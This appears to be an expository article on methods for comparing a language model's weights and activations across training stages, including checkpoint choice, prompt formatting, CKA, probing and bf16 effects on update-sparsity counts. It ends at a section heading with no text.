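# Measuring how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

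## What is compared when a model is trained further

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. What it computes for a given text depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and objective. Each stage after the first starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. To find out how a stage changed the network's internals, researchers compare an earlier checkpoint with a later one trained further from it.

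Researchers disagree about how much difference to expect between checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its knowledge in the first stage and the later stages mainly teach it the format and style of its answers. If this were fully correct, two checkpoints would differ little internally, and the differences would be close to the output. Laubrock's experiments support the claim about knowledge better than the prediction about location. For one set of texts, copying only the first six or eight of 32 layers from one checkpoint into the other was enough to transfer the change in the answers.

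### The training stages

Pretraining comes first. The data is a very large and varied body of text, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in it, given the tokens before. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as

$$J_{\mathrm{PT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $D$ for the text corpus and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The result is a base model. It has picked up a great deal about the world, but it does not reliably follow instructions, and it may continue a question with more questions.

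Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this kind of objective but trains on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$. Training maximizes the sum of $\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the pairs, where $\pi$ is the model. *Select and Improve* (2026) states that this optimization starts from the base model's weights, and most methods for comparing stages depend on this starting point.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, as *From Tokens To Agents*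 (2026) explains.

Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reward function $R(x,y)$ returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and training maximizes the average reward over responses the model generates. In SFT, the responses come from outside the model.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, but the order of its stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, splits base model training into pretraining, midtraining and a long-context extension, followed by SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. So DPO need not have the same effect in one family as in another. Some developers of open families publish a checkpoint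 after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such series of checkpoints for OLMo 2 models from 1 to 32 billion weights and for Tülu 3 8B, among others.

### One sentence passing through a model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked several models to label statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." as "TRUE" or "FALSE". Suppose this sentence is given to Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that Chopra (2026) fine-tuned in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, and that it splits into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model has 26 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,152 numbers.

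The model first looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each of the eight tokens. The vector for "France" initially depends on that token alone. Then the layers run one after another, and each has two parts. The attention part moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, such as from "Seattle" to "France". The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, through a large set of units called neurons.

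Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. For token $i$ after layer $l$ it is

$$h_i^{(l)} = e_i + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big),$$

with $e_i$ the embedding, $a_i^{(k)}$ the output of layer $k$'s attention and $m_i^{(k)}$ the output of its feed-forward part. The residual stream does no processing of its own. It works as a channel: every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

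These vectors are the activations. The Seattle sentence has $8\times1{,}152=9{,}216$ numbers after each layer, and 239,616 over all 26 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. If a question such as "Is this true or false?" follows the statement, information the model has computed about Seattle can affect the answer only if attention carries it to later tokens.

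A property of a text often corresponds to a direction among these vectors. Du and colleagues found a direction for truth by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. How far a new activation lies along this direction predicts fairly well whether the statement is true.

### Four levels of comparison

Weights don't depend on the input, so researchers can compare two checkpoints by subtracting one set of weights from the other, without running either model. Activations are computed from a particular text, so comparing them requires running the same text through both models and comparing the resulting vectors. Researchers can also compare an activation's causal role in each model by changing it partway through a run and measuring how the output changes. Finally, they can compare only the models' output behaviour, meaning their answers and the probabilities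 of those answers.

Agreement at one of these levels implies very little about the others. For example, reordering the neurons of a feed-forward sublayer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can change almost every weight entry without changing the output. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) uses this property. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, also leaves behaviour unchanged.

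A model's activations can stay similar through further training while its answers change. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. In OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3, the activations at the tokens of the text itself barely changed between the base and post-trained checkpoints. They scored 0.97 to 0.999 on CKA, which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Yet on textbook summaries, Apertus lost its ability to tell the two classes apart, with sensitivity falling from 0.43 before SFT to −0.04 after, where 0 is chance. Laubrock notes that CKA is biased upwards with 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions, so the high scores are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. It is more informative to compare them with the scores at the position where the model forms its answer, which went as low as 0.44.

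That pattern fits the one inference between levels that holds. If two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step alone accounts for the difference. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) give this rule in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and stress that the converse fails, because two models can produce similar outputs from dissimilar activations. Matching outputs can also depend on the test inputs, since two models may agree on easy inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

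Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually look for information in activations with a probe, a simple classifier fitted on them. Laubrock's probes separated human from AI textbook summaries almost perfectly (median sensitivity 3.70), while the models' own answers, with one exception, scored between −0.5 and 0.7. A classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so their success is weak evidence about the model in particular. Researchers fit the probe separately from the model, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) argues. Later layers may ignore the property, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with it, a risk that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also raises. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs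 a tiny network in which a perfect probe reads an activation that has no effect on the output. In real models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relies on do little to drive behaviour, but a smaller shared set influences both the probe and the model.

### Why two stages of one model line up

If two models with the same architecture are trained from different random starting weights, neuron 500 in one does not correspond to neuron 500 in the other, and the same is true of the coordinates of the residual stream. Comparing such models number by number requires matching them up first. A common procedure runs both models on the same data, computes the correlation $C(j,k)$ between every neuron $j$ in one and every neuron $k$ in the other, and searches for the reordering $\pi$ that maximizes $\sum_j C(j,\pi(j))$. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*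 (2022) used a matching algorithm even to pair up whole layers between copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. According to *Deep Model Merging* (2024), combining the weights of unaligned models can destroy features that each model had. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, most similarity measures are designed to ignore it, as Klabunde and colleagues explain.

Two stages of one model start out aligned because SFT begins with the earlier model's weights. There is no obvious reason for the small updates that follow to shuffle neurons or rotate the whole space. Laubrock's stitching experiments test this by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and passing the residual stream across the joint unchanged. If the two checkpoints had used different coordinates, the upper layers would have received something close to noise. Instead, the hybrids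 predicted ordinary text well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2.

Chopra's results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a task, the activations of Gemma 3 1B at the three layers measured still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals, compared token by token and coordinate by coordinate. That number would be meaningless if the two models' coordinates were unrelated. It doesn't prove that little changed, because similarity fell as low as 0.557 when Chopra broke the same activations into sparse features. Chopra also started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment shows what further fine-tuning does to a chat model, not what the first SFT does to a base model. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned separately from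 one parent use largely overlapping sets of neurons, with a moderate but systematic drop in overlap with the parent.

A further-trained model starts with the same coordinates as the original, but training can change what those coordinates represent. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (2020) found that neurons in image models may exchange roles during fine-tuning, possibly in large proportions. This is older work on a different kind of network, so I would not rely on it for language models, but it is a reason to test whether their neurons keep their roles instead of assuming they do.

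In Laubrock's results for Gemma 3, the median CKA scores were only 0.80 to 0.83 at the text tokens and 0.20 to 0.31 at the answer position. CKA is unaffected by rotations, so scores this low mean that the arrangement of the activations itself had changed.

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream play a special role, although in theory none should. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately. This is some further reason to compare two stages of a model's training coordinate by coordinate, but it doesn't mean that a given coordinate in one model corresponds to the same-numbered coordinate in an independently trained one.

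### Three questions about persistence

A mechanism persists if the later model still computes a behaviour from the same internal variables, used in the same way. For the model's handling of true and false statements, one can turn that into three tests:

1. Is the information still present? Fit a new classifier on the later model's activations and see whether it separates true statements from false ones.
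2. Is it still encoded in the same direction? Take a classifier fitted on the earlier model, leave it unchanged, and apply it to the later model's activations.
3. Is it still used in the same way? Push an activation along the direction, or swap in the activation from another run, and check whether the output shifts as it did in the earlier model.

A later model can pass the first test and fail the other two. Only an intervention can answer the last question, and the kind of intervention matters. Pushing the model's activations along a direction shows that the output responds to that direction, but not that the model relies on it in an ordinary run.

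Du and colleagues found that the answer to all three questions was yes for truthfulness in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. For refusal, the direction they extracted from the base model had little in common with the later models' directions and mostly failed to steer the final model. When they transplanted activations between checkpoints, base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base model. They take this to mean that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones. Whether two checkpoints use a representation in the same way can therefore depend on which checkpoint the activations come from.

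The following sections group the metrics by which of these questions they can be used to answer. CKA, for example, can't be used to answer the question about direction, because a rotation that moved every direction in the model would not change its score.

### Notation

The weight delta is $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$, where $W_0$ is a weight matrix in the earlier model and $W_1$ is the corresponding matrix in the later model.

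$X$ and $Y$ are the activations of the earlier and the later model at the same layer, on the same texts. Both have $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per dimension of the residual stream. For the Seattle sentence in Gemma 3 1B, $X$ and $Y$ are $8\times1{,}152$ matrices; a thousand sentences of that length would give 8,000 rows. Row $x_i$ of $X$ and row $y_i$ of $Y$ belong to the same token in the same text. Column $j$ is the same coordinate in both models, but comparing the two columns directly makes sense only to the extent that the later model still uses the earlier model's coordinates.

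## Choosing the checkpoints, the prompts and the token positions

Every metric that compares activations starts from the matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the researcher has to choose which two checkpoints, which texts and which tokens' activations go into them. These choices can matter more than the choice of metric. One pair of models described below has a CKA score of 0.85 at one layer and 0.15 at the next.

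### The pair of checkpoints

Comparing the base model with the final release is often the only option. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases, such as Llama 3, come without intermediate checkpoints, and that developers often interleave post-training methods rather than run them in sequence. A base-to-final comparison combines the effects of all these methods, and it can hide changes that partly cancel. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3's DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints for unwanted habits that the models had learned from their SFT data. The habits generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the paper found no simple rule that predicted which.

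Where a developer publishes a checkpoint from each stage, it is better to compare consecutive ones, such as the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Consecutive checkpoints can also be compared within pretraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, a family of models of different sizes all trained on the same data in the same order.

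Checkpoints compared as consecutive stages must lie on the same training branch. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at 7 billion weights: one base model, three on the "Think" branch, three on the "Instruct" branch and six on the branch with reinforcement learning alone. Comparing Think-DPO with Instruct-SFT would mix the effect of DPO with the difference between two SFT datasets. The branch isn't always clear from a checkpoint's name. Du and colleagues used an SFT model and an Instruct model for Llama 3.1 8B, but the SFT model is a separate fine-tune of the base on the Tülu 3 data, and Meta's Instruct model does not descend from it. Each can be compared with the base, but subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of the later stages.

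A training stage's effect in one model may not carry over to a larger model in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured how much each stage of OLMo 2 narrowed the range of likely continuations when the model writes stories. In the model with 7 billion weights, SFT cut this measure by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the model with 13 billion, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. These results are for outputs, but I see no reason to expect measures of internals to generalize better.

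Even checkpoints from consecutive training stages differ in several ways, because each stage has its own objective, data and length. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured public checkpoints, including four stages of OLMo 2 7B, and trained no models themselves. This design can show that a change happened between two stages, but it can't show that the objective caused it.

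Attributing a change to a particular feature of the training data requires training a control model. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained Llama 3 8B further on sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or broader terms. For each model, they trained a control on the original sentences, repeated until the datasets matched in size. The control's final-layer CKA with the base model was 0.796. The models trained on altered sentences scored 0.786 or 0.773, depending on how the researchers chose the replacement words. Roughly nine tenths of the drop from 1 therefore also appeared in the control. Without the control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the new words. Laubrock used the same logic with five fine-tuning runs from the OLMo 2 7B base. The runs shared 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added examples.

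A quick check for duplicate checkpoints comes before all this. If two checkpoint files are identical, every metric will show perfect persistence between them. Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model because of duplicate weights among its checkpoints.

### A prompt that both models can read

Post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark the start and end of the user's and assistant's turns. A base model has had little or no training on these tokens. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produce gibberish. The base model in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) didn't recognize the end of the user's turn, so it wrote out the role labels as plain text and repeated them. The researchers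 attributed its low score to its not having learned the chat format and evaluated it on raw prompts instead, because such a low baseline would have inflated their reported gains.

The common workaround is to give the base model plain text and the later model its template. That replaces one problem with another. Let $m$ be any measurement, $E$ the earlier model and $L$ the later one. Then

$$m(L_{\text{chat}})-m(E_{\text{raw}})=\big[m(L_{\text{raw}})-m(E_{\text{raw}})\big]+\big[m(L_{\text{chat}})-m(L_{\text{raw}})\big].$$

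The first bracket is the effect of the weights and the second is the effect of the format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* changed both at once when comparing the base and instruct versions of Qwen3. On introspective questions, the word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the instruct model's, but the data can't show how much of that 20-point difference comes from each effect. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format.

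In the main comparisons, Laubrock gives both checkpoints the same raw prompt, and labels comparisons across formats as confounded. *LLM DNA* (2025) provides some independent support for this choice. It computes a fingerprint of each model's behaviour to predict which models are related, and it did 1–3% better when chat models received raw prompts as well. The support is weak because that gain is smaller than the spread of the scores (about ±0.05).

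Users never meet the later model through raw prompts, and raw prompts will miss any change that appears only inside the template. The later model is therefore worth running both with and without the template, a design that *As a Language Model* (2026) defends as a legitimate way to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. With reasoning models, the reasoning can also be switched off. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also ran its Think checkpoints with an empty reasoning block already filled in, so that the same weights answered without reasoning first.

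Templates can also differ within one model family. The four model sizes in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) come with two templates. The part that opens the model's turn is 10 tokens long in one and 14 in the other, so a position such as "the fifth token from the end" means different things in the two. The researchers gave each trained model and its untrained counterpart the same template, then converted every prompt to tokens and back to check what the model had received.

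You can usually detect a bad prompt from the model's behaviour before you can detect it from any internal metric. Laubrock excluded a condition from the statistical comparisons if a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers. The base versions of Gemma 3 fell below this threshold on statements containing "not", at 18% and 25%.

Du and colleagues ran into a related failure. To locate knowledge, they ran each model on a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a run on a true statement, and recorded which replacements moved the answer towards "TRUE". This gives a map over layers and tokens for each model, and for nearly every dataset the base and post-trained maps correlated at 0.97 or more. The correlation was −0.08 for negated Spanish translations in the Mistral SFT model, but this is weak evidence of reorganization. That model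 gave "TRUE" a probability of about 78% on false statements, so almost any replacement appeared to work, a problem that checking accuracy first would have revealed.

### Whose completions both models read

Prompts are only half of the text. If the measurement covers response tokens, somebody must have written the response, and there are several candidates:

- The later model's own responses cover the behaviour that the stage trained, but the earlier model may find them very unlikely.
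- The earlier model's responses reverse the problem, and they may contain none of the new behaviour.
- Reference responses written by people favour neither model by design, though one of them may still find them much stranger than the other does.
- If each model reads its own responses, row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ no longer belong to the same token, so paired metrics don't apply.

When both models read the same tokens, any difference in their activations comes from the weights, but it is confounded by how predictable the text is to each model. Suppose the later model gives its own response an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the earlier model gives the same response −2.5, for perplexities of about 1.6 and 12. Many of the tokens are unexpected under the earlier model, and its activations will reflect that. The two models could look far apart on this response even if they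 handle familiar text in the same way.

I know of no correction that completely removes the effect of surprise, since a response typical of the new behaviour will be unlikely under the old model. Reporting both models' log-probabilities at least makes the problem visible. Measuring separately on responses from each model also helps, because a difference that appears on both sets is harder to attribute to surprise. The confound does not arise at the last token of the prompt, because neither model has processed any of the response by then.

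### Text from the stage's own training data

Ordinary web text or simple factual statements suit both checkpoints and fairly test whether a training stage damaged general abilities. But fine-tuning may change the network least on these texts, so high similarity on them could mean either that the stage left the mechanism unchanged or that the prompts didn't exercise what the stage trained.

Because their statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words had nothing to do with post-training, Du and colleagues also built a test set from the fine-tuning data. They had GPT-4o extract 100 factual statements from the Tülu 3 SFT data and write a false version of each by changing the subject, the object or the relation between them. They made sure that every extracted statement also appeared in the older Tülu 2 data, which the Mistral SFT model had trained on. On this set, the maps of base and post-trained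 models correlated at about 0.997 or higher in both families, as high as on the unrelated statements.

This is good evidence that unfamiliar test material didn't cause the earlier result, but it covers less than it seems to. The control is in-distribution only for the SFT models, because the developers of the two Instruct models used their own data. Although the statements came from the training data, the prompt format did not, since the models still saw four labelled examples followed by "This statement is:". Because the statements vary in length, Du and colleagues merged all tokens into three groups (those that differ between the true and the false version, the last token, and the rest). As with the other datasets, they also set the weaker half of each map's range to zero. A high correlation is easier to reach on such a coarse map, and only 55 pairs for Llama and 37 for Mistral had matching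 token counts.

To rule out memorization, Laubrock used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published. Researchers can use text from the training data to test whether a stage changed the network's internals on that text, and unseen text to test whether the change extends further.

### Which tokens' activations to compare

Averaging over all tokens gives one vector per text, which makes texts of different lengths comparable but dilutes local changes. If training changes the activation at only one token in a 50-token text, the average moves by 2% of that change. Averaging also reduces the number of rows from one per token to one per text, which affects the chance level of CKA.

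The model forms its answer at the last prompt token, so that is the natural place to look for a changed decision. Laubrock's interventions partly agree with the low CKA scores he found there. When he copied activations from one checkpoint into the other, copying from the middle layers onwards transferred the change in the answers at positions after the text, but not at the text positions. In earlier layers, the text positions contributed in one of the two models he traced. A claim that a training stage did not change the representation of the text therefore needs to specify the layer.

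The order of the question and the text in the prompt also matters. If the question follows the text, the activations at the text's tokens cannot depend on the question, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question comes first, the model can start computing the answer while it processes the text. Laubrock's default prompt for true and false statements put the question first, so for two models he repeated the measurement with the statement first.

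Chat-template tokens lie between the user's text and the answer, and crosscoder studies have found that much of what chat training adds is concentrated there. A base model is also least prepared for these tokens, so a large difference there is expected and isn't enough to distinguish a new mechanism from the effect of an untrained token. The first response tokens are useful for studying behaviours that show in how an answer opens, such as refusing. The surprise described above can build up with each further token.

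The clearest demonstration of how much position matters is in *One Model to Translate Them All?*. The researchers started from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, so their "base" is already a post-trained model. They fine-tuned all its weights eight separate times, once for each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. Each test sequence held an instruction, a source sentence and its translation. They left out the instruction, averaged the activations over either the source sentence or the translation, and computed CKA layer by layer. These are the scores at the last layer, 36, for the four models that translate from English:

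| Target language | Base vs fine-tuned, source | Base vs fine-tuned, translation | Between fine-tuned models, source | Between fine-tuned models, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Bengali | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Tamil | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Telugu | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The internals of the four fine-tuned models are nearly identical to each other on the English source, with similarity of 0.95 and above, but have very little in common on the translations. On the source, their similarity to the base model is only about 0.6, so fine-tuning changed how the models process English, and it did so in much the same way in all four.

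The choice of layer matters just as much. At layers 34 and 35, the translation tokens were closer to the base model (0.85 to 0.94) than the source tokens were (0.70 to 0.80), but at layer 36 the order is reversed. The paper also gives averages over bands of layers, which are hard to reconcile with the scores for individual layers. When the base and fine-tuned models are compared on the translations, the average for layers 28 to 36 is 0.64. That would require layers 28 to 33 to average about 0.63, although layer 34 scores 0.91 and layers 12 to 27 average 0.92. Either the researchers computed the averages and the individual scores differently, or one set is wrong.

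Unlikely text is probably a confound here too. The base model could barely translate from English into these languages. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, was 5.9 for Hindi and 0.6 for Telugu, so it was reading sentences it would almost never have written. When the translation was into English, where the base model did better, its last-layer CKA with the fine-tuned models on the translation was 0.69 to 0.82. Those models also had less to learn about producing the target language, so the figures can't separate the effect of unlikely text from the effect of that learning. For the comparisons between fine-tuned models, the notation doesn't make clear whether two models read the same translations or each read its own language's. If each read its own, part of the gap is due to the difference between texts.

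Layers need a selection rule for the same reason. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their plots because an earlier version of the analysis had picked the best layer by its accuracy on the test data. They also warn that the layer they steered at changed between checkpoints, which could explain part of an apparent trend.

### What to record

Another person can repeat the measurement if the write-up gives:

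- the exact name and revision of both checkpoints, the stages that lie between them, and confirmation that the weights differ;
- the full prompt as each model received it, in tokens, including any template, system message and example questions;
- who wrote the responses, with what sampling settings, and the average log-probability each model gives them;
- where the texts came from, how many there were, and whether either model trained on them;
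- the token positions as a rule ("last token of the statement"), and whether averaging came before or after the metric;
- the layers, and the data used to choose them;
- each model's accuracy on the task, and the rule for excluding cases;
- the number format and the hardware, since Laubrock saw scores shift by up to 0.10 nats (units of log-probability) between two types of GPU and compared each run only with its own unmodified baseline.

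## Measuring the size, sparsity and location of weight changes

Comparing weights doesn't require choosing prompts, responses or token positions. The difficulty is the number format of the checkpoint files, which affects the results so much that two groups of researchers have interpreted similar counts in nearly opposite ways.

### Relative norm and update sparsity

For each weight matrix, the relative norm of the weight delta is

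$$r=\frac{\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert_F}{\lVert W_0\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $r=0.01$, the delta is 1% as large as the original matrix. A single figure for the whole model can hide one matrix that changed much more than the others, so it is better to compute $r$ for each matrix.

Update sparsity is the share of weights that kept their value. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the earlier and later model's weights and there are $n$ of them,

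$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\#\{i:\theta^1_i\neq\theta^0_i\}}{n}.$$

A sparse update doesn't make the model sparse, because the weights that stayed the same are mostly not zero.

The two measures are independent. A matrix of one million weights, each with magnitude 0.01, has a norm of 10. If training moves every weight by 0.0001, the delta has norm 0.1, so $r$ is 1% and the sparsity is 0%. If training instead moves 10,000 of the weights by 0.001 each, $r$ is still 1%, but the sparsity is 99%.

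To compute both for a pair of checkpoints:

1. Check the number format of each file. If one holds 32-bit numbers and the other bf16, round the 32-bit file to bf16 before counting. Otherwise nearly every weight will appear to have changed, and the conversion alone will produce an $r$ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2%.
2. Match the matrices by name and shape. If the later model has extra rows for new special tokens, leave those rows out.
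3. Convert both matrices to 32 bits, subtract, and compute $r$.
4. Count the weights whose stored bits are identical, for each matrix and then for the whole model.

### Sparse updates in published models

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured update sparsity between public checkpoints from before and after a training stage, counting two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. They covered ten models and seven algorithms. They call all seven algorithms reinforcement learning, although DPO and several others are preference training in the sense used here.

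Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model for over 8,000 steps. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the version with 70 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged across three base-to-SFT pairs. An appendix also lists a Mistral model at 53.2%, which is below the range given for reinforcement learning.

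The weight changes were spread across the layers. They were similarly sparse in almost every matrix, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The changes also had nearly full rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model in full, recorded which weights had changed, and went back to the starting checkpoint. Then they repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient (the signal the optimizer uses to update each weight) to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps.

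The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% accuracy over five tests, against 40.3% for the fully trained model. With PRIME, it scored 72.2% on 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8%. The restricted and fully trained models also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0% of them equal for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

The accuracy result is more informative than the agreement in weights, much of which was guaranteed. Weights outside the recorded set stayed within the tolerance of their starting values in the full run and could not change in the restricted one. The released PRIME model kept 77.0% of its weights unchanged. If the run in this experiment did the same, 77 of the 90.5 percentage points of agreement were guaranteed, and only about three in five of the remaining weights reached the same value in both runs. With a looser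 tolerance of 0.0001 the agreement is 100%, but the paper doesn't report how many of the starting model's weights would also match the trained model's at that tolerance.

### What bf16 can store

Model files usually hold weights in bf16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. For a weight with $2^e\le|w|<2^{e+1}$, the gap between neighbouring values is $2^{e-7}$, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight's magnitude.

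A weight of 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156), where adjacent bf16 values are $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006, apart. The nearest value bf16 can store is 0.0100098, and the next one up is 0.0100708. Conversion to bf16 rounds to the nearest storable value, so a change shows up only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two of them, which takes a change of about half the gap. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use the rule of thumb $|w|/256$ for this threshold, which gives 0.00004 for this weight (half the gap is about 0.00003).

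A typical training step is much smaller than the change needed to alter a weight's stored value. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent magnitude, so its step size depends little on the gradient's size and is usually close to the learning rate, the setting that scales every step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is common in reinforcement learning, the step is about a tenth of the needed change, so ten or more steps in the same direction would have to add up before the stored value changed.

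By the same rule, a weight must be smaller than about $256\times0.000003\approx0.0008$ for one ordinary step to change it. Miahi and Belilovsky found that 94.8 to 97.6% of the weights were above this cut-off in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The cut-off rises in proportion to the learning rate. At ten times the learning rate it would be about 0.008, not far below the median weight in those models (0.010 to 0.018), so a single step could change a large share of the weights.

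Rounding might also explain the result for the normalization layers. Their weights start training at 1, and a weight near 1 has to move by about 0.004 before its rounded value changes.

### Two tests for an unchanged weight

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is too large for small weights. Below a magnitude of about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. A weight of 0.0001 can change by a tenth of its value without being counted as changed. When both files are in bf16, any error from the tolerance overstates sparsity.

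Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their counts with smaller tolerances, which shows how much the tolerance affects the results. At 0.00000001, the test is nearly the same as exact equality, since it can miss a change only if the weight is below about 0.000002.

| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
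| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |

GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms; KTO and SimPO are preference-training methods. Eurus looks 27 points sparser than DeepSeekMath under the loose test, but the difference is under 4 points with the strict one. Comparisons between models are therefore even less reliable than the individual figures.

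Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight $w$ and its later value $\hat w$ as equal if

$$|\hat w-w|\le 10^{-3}\max(|w|,|\hat w|).$$

Two different bf16 values always differ by at least $2^{-8}$, or 0.39%, of the larger one. A threshold of 0.1% therefore treats two values as equal only if they are identical, which is equivalent to comparing the stored bits.

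By this test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged in a newer set of models, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. In one pipeline, SFT of Qwen3 8B left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5%. Two other models started from Qwen3 14B and reached similar accuracy in mathematics, one through SFT, which left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and one through reinforcement learning, which left 68.3%. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model left between 36.3% and 53.8% unchanged.

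Zhu and colleagues note that these figures are lower than the earlier ones and argue that this shows the need for a better test. But they also measured different models, so the table above is clearer evidence of the test's effect. The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning appears with either test.

### One step and a whole training stage

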